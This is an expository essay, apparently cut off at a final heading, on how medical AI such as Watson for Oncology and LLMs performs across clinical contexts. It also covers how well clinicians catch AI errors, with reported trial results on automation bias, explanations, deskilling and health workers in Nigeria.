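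In the late 2010s IBM tried to bring a leading hospital's treatment advice to other hospitals with a system called Watson for Oncology. It read a patient's records and labelled each possible treatment as recommended, worth considering or advised against. According to Price, its advice was based on what oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering would do for a similar patient, and IBM licensed the system to hundreds of hospitals around the world. Oncologists who tried it in Mexico thought it would be especially useful in clinics without subspecialists.

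Researchers mostly tested Watson by counting how often it agreed with local doctors, usually a tumour board, which is a panel of specialists who decide on treatment together. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists results from three Asian countries:

| | India | Thailand | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 93% | 76% | 79% |
| Lung cancer | 96% | 91% | 97% |
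| Bowel cancer | 81% colon, 93% rectal | 89% | 89% (stage II colon) |

Regional guidelines lay behind many of the Thai disagreements, while money was the main reason for those over breast and lung cancer in China.

How often Watson for Oncology agrees with local specialists depends heavily on what researchers count as agreement. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies from China, India and South Korea. Watson agreed with the specialists in 82 per cent of cases when treatments it listed as worth considering were included, but in 53 per cent when only those it recommended were counted. Agreement was lowest for stomach cancer, at 58 per cent even by the broader measure. Most of the stomach cancer patients were Korean, but Zhou and colleagues attribute the low agreement to differences between Chinese and American surgery and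 guidelines, which can exist without any shortage of resources.

Results also varied within countries. One Chinese lung cancer study that Zhou and colleagues include found only 66 per cent agreement, compared with the 97 per cent in the table. The researchers estimated that agreement would have been 93 per cent if Watson had offered two drugs that Chinese doctors use in place of Western ones. Most of the disagreement was therefore over drugs that the Chinese doctors considered equally good.

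Other disagreements did come from a lack of resources. Watson recommended the drug trastuzumab for a common type of breast cancer, but it was so expensive that Chinese patients often had to start with chemotherapy. It also recommended drugs that were not on sale in China. Any local oncologist would recognise these obvious mismatches.

Zhou and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, in which a Chinese patient had both lung cancer and active tuberculosis. Watson recommended the standard treatment, chemotherapy with radiotherapy. The hospital could provide it, but it could have made the tuberculosis spread rapidly and kill the patient, so the doctors treated the tuberculosis first. Here Watson overlooked a second disease rather than the lack of a nurse, but the result was similar, because the recommendation looked reasonable but was dangerous to follow.

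Even a high agreement rate is weak evidence that patients do well, because the software and the doctors may both be recommending an inferior treatment. When they disagree, either may be wrong. Fierce Biotech's *Study: IBM Watson agrees with cancer docs* reports that Andrew Norden, a senior health officer at IBM, accepted that a study of 638 Indian breast cancer cases was not designed to show who was right, but still thought that 90 per cent agreement validated the system as useful. Patients also may not get the treatment that both recommend. Zhou and colleagues describe Korean patients for whom both Watson and the doctors recommended the drug regorafenib. Some of them received older chemotherapy instead because the national insurance didn't cover regorafenib.

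A better test came from Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) paired Watson's choices with the treatments the hospital's doctors had given. Where the two differed, a panel of experienced oncologists judged them without knowing which was which. Both choices counted as acceptable in 219 of the 313 pairs, including 166 identical pairs that the panel did not review. The panel rejected only Watson's choice in 47 pairs, only the doctors' in 19, and both in 28. Watson's choice was therefore unacceptable in 24 per cent of all pairs, and the doctors' in 15 per cent.

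These results are respectable for software built in another country, and they show that local doctors are an imperfect standard. However, IBM funded the study, and "acceptable" meant only that a treatment followed the hospital's own practice. Suwanvecho and colleagues also excluded cases in which Watson's options were unavailable in Thailand, so the results omit the obvious mismatches.

A more basic limitation of all these tests was that they needed oncologists to compare Watson with, so they could take place only in hospitals that had some. Nobody could use them to find out how Watson would do in clinics without oncologists, where the Mexican doctors thought it would help most.

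### Can a model take the clinic into account?

A user can tell an LLM that the clinic has no oncology nurse, which was not possible with Watson. The most direct test would give a model the same patient's case twice, once with a list of the clinic's drugs, staff and equipment and once without. Published tests of exactly this kind are hard to find, but a few come close.

*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an LLM could predict, from the clinic notes of Ugandan children with epilepsy, which drugs the doctor had prescribed. With a basic prompt, one of the model's three guesses exactly matched the prescription for 44 per cent of children who were on a single drug at their first visit. Neurologists who reviewed its reasoning found that it had the medical knowledge but fell back on Western prescribing habits.

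With a prompt that doctors had written, the figure rose to 78 per cent. It rose to 90 per cent when the model wrote its own rules by comparing its guesses with the real prescriptions of 50 patients and keeping only lessons that came up in more than one visit. The same rules scored 87 per cent on a second group of Ugandan patients. Older kinds of software trained on the first group fell from about 70 per cent to about 40 on the second. So training on local data does not guarantee that a system will work elsewhere in the same country.

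Even with its learned rules, the LLM still matched the first-visit prescription for only 31 per cent of the children in the first group who needed several drugs. As Rajesh and colleagues acknowledge, a prescription that matches the doctor's isn't necessarily the best one. A doctor may prescribe a drug only because it is cheap or in stock, so the model could learn to treat a choice made because of a shortage as good medicine, and might continue to do so after the supply improves.

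Written guidance can also change a model's advice a great deal. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* (2025) tested GPT-4 on five invented patients with hepatitis B, chosen because WHO's old and new guidelines recommend different treatment for them. Agreement with the new guidelines rose from 51 to 91 per cent when the model had access to them, but WHO guidelines do not list what a particular clinic has in stock.

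Some models may need less adaptation to local conditions than these results suggest. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) examined 1,469 patient visits in Kenyan primary care clinics that used an LLM with no extra training and no added information about local conditions. The LLM's suggestions were largely appropriate to the local context. This may be because primary care mostly relies on simple treatments, which work about as well in a small clinic as in a large hospital. If so, contextual bias would be a smaller problem in primary care than in cancer care or surgery.

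*Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature Medicine* Perspective from Marinka Zitnik's group at Harvard, calls for models that adapt by themselves. It uses "contextual errors" for outputs that look plausible but miss something important about the patient or situation. The term is broader than Price's contextual bias because such an error can affect a single patient, even in the hospital where the developers trained the software.

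An earlier version of the article, *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of an emergency patient who has never seen the oncologist. The obvious advice, a reminder to make an appointment, may not help if the patient lives far from the clinic, has no childcare or can't take time off work. Li and colleagues suggest a chatbot that monitors the patient's symptoms at home and reports to the medical team. That may well be better than a reminder, but it works only if the patient has a phone and the team has time to read the reports.

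Li and colleagues propose "context switching", in which a model identifies the kind of patient, clinic and user involved and adjusts its reasoning without retraining. For instance, it might recommend a hospital stay instead of outpatient treatment in a region where follow-up care is hard to get. They doubt that existing methods are enough. The quality of a prompt depends on the writer's knowledge and time, and staff at a busy rural clinic have little opportunity to try several versions. Looking up documents helps only if somebody has written good ones about that setting. Retraining needs carefully prepared data and can make the model worse at other tasks.

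Context switching is so far a goal rather than a tested system. Li and colleagues describe it as applying existing knowledge flexibly, and a good LLM can probably work out that strong chemotherapy is riskier without specialist nurses. But in the invented example, the right choice depended on whether side effects would kill 20 per cent of patients or 30. If nobody has measured this in similar hospitals, an LLM cannot work out the figure by applying existing knowledge, however flexibly.

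### The pull towards costlier care

Software trained at rich hospitals may also recommend expensive care. Price points out that academic medical centres treat patients more intensively than other hospitals do, and software that learns from them will tend to recommend the same. Suppose it keeps suggesting PET scans, an expensive type of imaging, to a community hospital that has no scanner. The staff can ignore the suggestion each time, but after a year they may press the hospital to buy one. The hospital may need the scanner, or the software may suggest the scans only because they were routine where it was trained, in which case the money would be better spent on something else. Recommending frequent follow-up visits would be hardest on poor patients, who are less able to make them.

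The evidence for this pull is mixed. Trastuzumab and regorafenib fit the pattern, and the Bangkok panel rejected one of Watson's lung cancer choices partly because it cost more than the doctors' treatment. But in another lung cancer case, the panel preferred Watson's choice because it was more affordable. Price also cites research suggesting that American teaching hospitals may not be as expensive as people thought.

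### Don't doctors have the same problem?

One objection is that contextual bias is not unique to AI, since doctors who move from rich hospitals to poorer ones also have to adapt. Price's most modest reply is that the bias would be worth knowing about even if AI were no worse than the rest of medicine. That is true, but it gives no reason to worry more about medical AI than about medical textbooks.

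Price's complaint that software gives no reasons was only partly true even of Watson, which linked its recommendations to guidelines and published studies. But a doctor can learn little from a linked clinical trial about how many nurses the trial hospitals had. A health worker can ask an LLM what a clinic would need to give a treatment safely, though one who has never seen the treatment given may not think to ask. A doctor who trained at a cancer centre remembers the nurses there and will notice when a clinic lacks such staff.

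Price's point that software cannot learn from a clinic that sends no data back is harder to answer, because learning while in use does seem to work where data are available. Harvard's Rajpurkar Lab tested one AI system in 23 hospitals across 12 countries and found that its error rate nearly tripled from one hospital to another. The lab also found that continual learning, in which a model keeps updating on new data, helped.

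The Ugandan study suggests that the amount of data may be less of an obstacle than Price feared in 2019, since notes from 50 patients made a large difference. But those patients attended referral centres staffed by specialist paediatric neurologists, whose prescriptions were worth copying. Software trained on records from a clinic without a specialist would copy whatever the staff already do, including their mistakes. To improve on their decisions, it would need data on which patients recovered and which died, and on more than one treatment. If every patient gets the strong chemotherapy, nobody can learn from the records that the mild one would have cured more of them.

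## When can a skilled clinician catch the error?

Researchers found most of the errors described so far by comparing a system's output with the right answer for hundreds or thousands of patients. A clinician reviewing the output has only one patient to judge from and usually doesn't know the right answer. Price ranks four reasons to doubt that the clinician will correct the system's mistakes, from weakest to strongest: ignorance, reliance on the algorithm, lost skill and absence. Absence matters most for poor clinics, but the other three can affect even a specialist in a well-staffed hospital. Researchers have run experiments on each of those three.

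### The arithmetic of review

A reviewer can do good only when the AI is wrong, and harm only when it is right. Suppose the AI is right with probability p. When it is right, the reviewer overturns it anyway at rate w, and when it is wrong, the reviewer repairs the error at rate c. The share of patients who end up with the right answer is then:

p(1 − w) + (1 − p)c

Without a reviewer, the share of right answers would be p. So review helps only if (1 − p)c, the share of all answers that the reviewer corrects, is greater than pw, the share that the reviewer changes from right to wrong. The table uses invented numbers.

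| Invented example | AI alone | With a specialist (w = 0.02, c = 0.60) | With a weaker reviewer (w = 0.05, c = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that suits the clinic | 90% | 94% | 86.5% |
| AI with contextual bias | 75% | 88.5% | about 74% |

The weaker reviewer lowers accuracy in both clinics, despite overturning only one right answer in twenty. When the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, it gives nine right answers for every error, so a reviewer improves accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to correct an error as to overturn a right answer. The specialist is thirty times as likely, but the weaker reviewer is only twice as likely. When the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, the threshold falls to three times, which the weaker reviewer still does not reach.

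Contextual bias makes a good reviewer more valuable. The specialist adds about 4 percentage points in the first clinic and 13.5 in the second, where the AI fits less well. A clinic therefore loses more by not having a specialist when the AI fits it poorly.

The formula also implies that if the AI were right 99 per cent of the time, the same specialist would lower accuracy to 97.6 per cent. Price argued in 2019 that care gets worse on average if doctors regularly second-guess an algorithm that is better than they are, so some deference to the machine is desirable.

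This model counts all mistakes as equal, though missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. It also treats w and c as fixed, when both depend on the situation. Price told University of Michigan Law School that people tend to defer to a machine that has done a pretty good job, so c may fall as p rises. Price added that many clinicians have no time to double-check, and a specialist who doesn't check the AI's output can't correct its errors. Contextual bias could lower c as well as p, because a doctor who trained in the same kind of hospital as the AI may share its blind spots.

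More seriously, this model of oversight works only if the reviewer has something to review. Epic's sepsis model raised no alert for two-thirds of the sepsis patients at Michigan, so clinicians had nothing to overrule. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects physicians' reasoning, adds that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time. They cannot judge from these whether a model's risk scores are accurate across a whole population. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's model before anyone outside the company tested it.

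### When the doctor doesn't know either

Much of ordinary medicine lacks solid evidence. Price cites a review of clinical trials that found 396 "medical reversals", in which a trial contradicted something doctors were already doing. Doctors who make a mistake without AI are unlikely to correct it when the AI makes the same one. For example, the community surgeons who attempt the bigger gallbladder operation would be unlikely to object to software that recommended it. Doctors may also overrule a correct recommendation because it conflicts with their own mistaken beliefs.

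An experiment with skin specialists shows how often each of these things happens. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave multiple-choice dermatology questions to 46 physicians from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after their residency. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, and only one of the 46 got worse.

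This is a large improvement, but the LLM did better still. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that it was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. Physician review therefore lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. Physicians ended up wrong in about 10 per cent of the decisions the LLM got right (w), and right in about 34 per cent of those it got wrong (c). That makes c roughly three times w, but it needed to be seven times w for the reviewed answers to match the LLM's accuracy.

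By the same counts, the LLM was wrong in 92 decisions. In 44 of them, the physician's first answer was also wrong, and none of those 44 ended up right. In the other 48, the physician started with the right answer, kept it 31 times and abandoned it 17 times. Ignorance therefore explains 44 of the 61 uncaught errors and reliance on the LLM explains the other 17, although Price considers reliance the stronger reason. The study's design may have influenced this result, since people can probably resist bad advice more easily after committing to their own answer.

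When the LLM was right but the physicians ended up wrong, the cause was also mostly that they didn't know the answer. In 61 of these 67 cases, they had started with a wrong answer and did not accept the LLM's correct one.

Someone who could always tell whether the physician's or the LLM's answer was right would have scored 94 per cent, well above both the physicians and the LLM. One of the two usually had the right answer, but the physicians often couldn't tell which to trust.

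This was already a problem with much older models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 American physicians to work through difficult written cases, either with their usual reference sources or with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 74 per cent without GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians had written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

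### Following bad advice

The two forms of automation bias are following a wrong recommendation and missing something because the software didn't flag it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan that tested how physicians respond to wrong recommendations. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of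 cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the others.

If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the physicians in the flawed-advice group must have correctly diagnosed about 62 per cent of the cases with flawed advice. That is close to the invented specialist's repair rate. But NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of those who avoided the errors may never have seen them.

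The 14-point loss is relative to physicians who had ChatGPT's unaltered advice. A KAUST seminar abstract, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), wrongly describes the comparison group as unassisted. The trial shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but it doesn't show the more alarming result that bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes evidence for that result from a simulated study of 223 health professionals, whose accuracy fell significantly below their baseline when the AI was wrong.

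Experience helps clinicians catch errors, but less than one might hope. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

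| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the software's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to get the rating right, though even they failed more than half the time. A hospital that tried the software only on cases it handled well could easily conclude that a novice reviews it as well as an expert does.

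Sánchez cautions that no patient depended on these readings and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a mammography system in normal use would make. This criticism is fair if the question is how often Swedish or American screening goes wrong. A system badly matched to a rural clinic might well err that often, but the clinic's staff would also have more chances to learn not to trust it.

A missing AI flag can be as harmful as a wrong one. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten readers from Britain's breast screening service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent with the AI. The readers could evidently find many of these cancers themselves, but missed more of them when the software marked nothing. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors,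 so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Pathologists have followed wrong advice less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and judged whether it was above 25 per cent. In 560 assessments with AI, they changed their judgement to match the AI's 67 times. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38, about 7 per cent of all assessments. Time pressure did not make them change their judgement more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

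*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a still lower rate in a trial of AI for lung pathology. Accuracy got worse after AI advice in only 0.6 per cent of observations, and it improved more often than that. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3 per cent), so the pathologists had few chances to follow it into error. The result is reassuring for hospitals where the AI is that accurate. If contextual bias made the AI wrong ten times as often, the harm would probably be several times larger.

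Clinicians may miss some AI errors for the same reasons they miss a colleague's. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. A junior doctor who defers to a mistaken consultant has the same problem, but a popular AI system can make the same mistake in thousands of clinics rather than one hospital.

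### Do explanations help?

An obvious remedy is for the software to show its reasons, so that a clinician can reject a recommendation based on bad ones. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with an error much like contextual bias, in which the AI was consistently wrong about a particular kind of patient. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see an AI's predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians decided whether patients who were struggling to breathe had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

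Clinicians were right about 73 per cent of the time without AI, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that a biased model lowered their accuracy by more than 11 points, or by about 9 points when it came with explanations. A normal model with explanations raised accuracy by more than 4 points. Explanations therefore recovered very little of the loss, and even with them the biased model lowered accuracy by more than the normal model raised it.

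These explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan. But a clinician who sees that the software used bone density still has to realise that it is of little use in diagnosing pneumonia, and then has to diagnose the patient without help. The software's answer might also be correct even though it relied on an irrelevant feature.

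Explanations may add little even when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw the AI's prediction. It rose to 88.5 per cent when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction, but this second increase was not statistically significant.

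Sánchez points out that many explanation methods run after the prediction and only approximate how the model reached it. Different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction, and a persuasive explanation may increase trust without making errors easier to recognise.

Citations seem more useful because a doctor can read them and judge whether they support the answer. In the dermatology experiment, physicians who had started with a wrong answer accepted the LLM's correct one 77 per cent of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34 per cent of the time if they thought none did. This was sensible, because the LLM was right 93 per cent of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting source, and 66 per cent of the time otherwise.

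The same habit misled them when the LLM was wrong. Physicians who had begun with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the LLM's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when a source did. The difference is large enough to take seriously, though the numbers are small and the experiment didn't randomise source quality. Physicians who already found the LLM's answer convincing may have read its sources generously.

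Contextual bias makes citations even less reliable as a safeguard. An LLM that recommends strong chemotherapy to a hospital without oncology nurses could cite a genuine guideline that fully supports the recommendation. A reviewer who checked the guideline carefully would find nothing wrong, because it was written for hospitals that have those nurses.

### Better ways to combine doctor and machine

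Changing how the physician and the AI work together has had better results. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues, and also used GPT-4, but gave it instructions designed for collaboration. The physician and the AI each analysed the case. The AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed, criticised each diagnosis and invited discussion.

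The 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, averaged 75 per cent with ordinary resources, 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when it did so second. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, which was not significantly different. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement on the earlier trial to the new workflow, because the model alone had scored about as well in both. This seems plausible, although the two trials had different participants.

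Physicians who answered first still sometimes did worse after seeing the AI's analysis. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8 per cent of cases and rose in 36 per cent. The AI's second opinion was also not fully independent. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's own diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3 per cent of the time when the AI had gone first. A doctor could easily mistake this overlap for confirmation when the AI was partly repeating what the doctor had told it.

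*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports another trial, which tried to warn physicians about bad advice. In the trial, 72 physicians trained in AI received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, plus an accuracy score and a green-to-red traffic light for each recommendation. The score was the average rating from three LLMs of different families. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

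This safeguard is cheap and could work without a specialist. However, the researchers deliberately inserted the errors, so other LLMs probably found them fairly easy to recognise. They may be much worse at recognising an error that comes from their shared training on rich-country medicine. If all three models assume that a clinic has oncology nurses, the light will be green even when the clinic has none.

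Training physicians to use AI may also help, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. KAUST credits a structured AI literacy course with raising diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points in an earlier trial in Pakistan. This appears to be the trial in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, but all 60 physicians in it had already taken the course, so the gain probably came from having an LLM. The result is still encouraging because the gain is far larger than the two points that Goh and colleagues found in America.

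The strongest evidence for human review with AI comes from cancer screening. Sánchez summarises the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, while specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8 per cent of patients when software marked possible polyps on the screen, compared with 40.4 per cent without it.

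These results are much more impressive than those of any small experiment with planted errors, because they include both the AI's real errors and its real successes. Neither trial had an AI-only group, so they do not show that clinicians with AI beat the AI alone, which is a harder standard to meet. Liu and colleagues, whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance. But a doctor can improve a great deal and still do worse than the software.

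Sánchez suggests that review might work better in screening than in general diagnosis because the AI's output is easier to check. A doctor can quickly decide whether a box drawn by software contains a polyp, but checking an LLM's diagnosis of a complicated patient takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

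If Sánchez is right, a reviewer's chance of catching a contextual error depends on how visible the error is. A local doctor can see at once that the clinic doesn't stock the recommended drug, but nobody can tell by looking at a patient that a treatment's death rate will be ten times higher in this hospital than in the one where the software learned to recommend it.

### Losing the skill to check

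Price's third reason draws on an argument by Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau. They argue that as medical AI improves, malpractice law and other pressures will push doctors to rely on it, until they no longer know enough to practise well without it or to judge how well it is working. Price does not accept all of this, but expects fewer people will bother to train in a task that software does as well as they can.

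The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using polyp-detection software. They compared colonoscopies the doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, 1,443 in total. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

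A six-point loss in three months would be worrying, and surprisingly fast for people with years of practice. But the study was not randomised, and Sánchez points out that the season, a general trend or a change in which patients had colonoscopies without AI could explain some or all of the fall.

A larger study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again, and counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

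| Norwegian doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The small decline among experienced doctors could easily be chance, although the study cannot rule out a loss of about five points. Inexperienced doctors clearly did better with the software. After adjustment for differences between patients, their performance once the software was removed was about the same as at the start. But they had gained well over a year of practice by then, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline either, and note that it has the same weakness.

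The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured how well they did without it, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using the software. That would reassure a hospital that gives up its AI system, but not a clinic where the internet connection fails every few days, because its staff would keep switching between working with the software and without it, much as the Polish doctors did.

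All of these doctors had learned to find polyps without AI. Even the least experienced of the Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began. Price worries mostly about people who will train with the software from their first day. They may never learn to do the task alone, so they would have no earlier skill to recover when the software fails.

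## What happens when the person in the loop has less training than the task needs?

The doctors in those experiments had all trained for the task they were checking, but in an understaffed clinic in Nigeria or Kenya, the person who reads the AI's advice often lacks that training. This is a milder problem than the provider absence Price describes, because a mid-level health worker can recognise some errors. Researchers in both countries have tested how well such workers use an LLM's advice.

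In these studies the worker wrote a plan and the LLM commented on it, so each was checking the other.

### Two plans for every patient in Kano

Community health extension workers in Nigeria take a three-year diploma focused on prevention, basic treatment and maternal care. They are supposed to work under a nurse or physician, but in rural clinics they may be the main provider. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 of these workers as they saw 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano between January and May 2025.

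For every patient, the worker took a history, did an examination and wrote a care plan with a diagnosis, any tests to order and the drugs to give. The clinic's software sent this plan to an LLM instructed to reply as a senior physician would, and the worker could then revise the plan. Next, a physician examined the same patient from scratch and treated them, so the worker's plans never affected anyone's care. Research staff then offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if the physician hadn't ordered any. Finally, the physician read the worker's two plans, without knowing which one came after the LLM's advice, and judged how much harm each would have done.

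These physicians had met the patient, whereas the judges in most studies of this kind see only the clinic's notes and so can't know what the health worker failed to notice.

The LLM led the workers to change the prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients, the diagnosis for 41 per cent and the tests for 33 per cent. The physicians found an error in 64 per cent of the original plans, so there was plenty to improve.

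But the revised plans were hardly better. The share with an error fell by less than one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The share that left out a necessary drug fell by 2.5 points, and the share that left out a necessary instruction fell by 2.2. Tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. For 51 per cent of patients, the physicians thought the two plans equally harmful. For the rest, they preferred the revised plan only slightly more often.

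The laboratory tests also showed little improvement. The table shows how many patients tested positive and how many of them would have had the test under each plan.

| Condition | Patients who tested positive | Worker's original plan | Worker's revised plan | Physician's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Anaemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

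After reading the LLM's advice, the workers ordered 42 more tests for anaemia and urinary tract infection but found only two more cases. They also missed one malaria case after reading the advice, because a worker misunderstood it. The advice was to confirm that the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

The table also shows that the physicians were an imperfect standard. They ordered a blood test for only four of the 49 people with anaemia, so moving a plan closer to the physician's did not always improve it. Physicians still make a difference in such clinics. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in which sending one more physician to a Nigerian public clinic significantly improved patients' outcomes.

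### Why the notes looked better than the care

Three academic physicians in Kano also judged the workers' plans for 59 of these patients, without meeting the patients. Two of the three physicians reviewed each case. The 59 were not typical, because the researchers chose patients whose original plan the on-site physician had rated as very harmful or whose two plans had received very different ratings.

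| Revised plans compared with original plans, same 59 patients | On-site physicians | Academic reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −3.6 points | −15.8 points |
| Plans with a risk of short-term harm | −5.0 points | −12.5 points |
| Plans with a risk of lasting harm | −6.5 points | −8.4 points |
| Plans judged the less harmful of the two | −7.1 points | +25.4 points |

The differences the academic reviewers found were all statistically significant, but those the on-site physicians found could all be due to chance. Both groups found similar falls in the risk of lasting harm, though the on-site physicians saw such a risk in about 47 per cent of the original plans and the academic reviewers in only 20 per cent. The widest gap in the table is over which plan was less harmful, but its size is uncertain because there were only 59 patients.

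The reviewers' reliance on written records probably explains only part of the disagreement. LLMs are good at making notes complete and consistent, but such notes can still be wrong if the worker never asked about an important symptom. However, the academic reviewers also had the on-site physician's notes and all the test results, and they thought the physician had made a serious error in only two cases. They largely accepted the physician's account of the patient, but still disagreed about the worker's plans.

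Abaluck and colleagues went through the cases by hand and found that most of the disagreement was about high blood pressure. The LLM's advice led workers to do more about it, even though the LLM's instructions described it as a low priority unless the patient had signs of severe heart disease. The academic reviewers expected much more benefit from these changes than the on-site physicians did. In one example from the paper, a patient had a painful leg and a blood pressure of 163/107. The LLM still put the blood pressure first, and warned that the planned painkiller, naproxen, could raise it further.

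Either group could be right. The academic reviewers had four years of postgraduate training and may have understood the long-term danger better. But blood pressure drugs work only while patients keep taking them, and patients at these clinics rarely came back. A physician who had just talked to the patient may have doubted that one prescription would lead to years of treatment. As with the strong chemotherapy, the value of the advice depends on what happens after the patient goes home, which the study didn't measure.

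Hostility to AI does not seem to explain the on-site physicians' low ratings. When they guessed which plan the LLM had influenced, they were right 58 per cent of the time, and they tended to give higher ratings to plans they believed it had influenced.

### Which advice the workers followed

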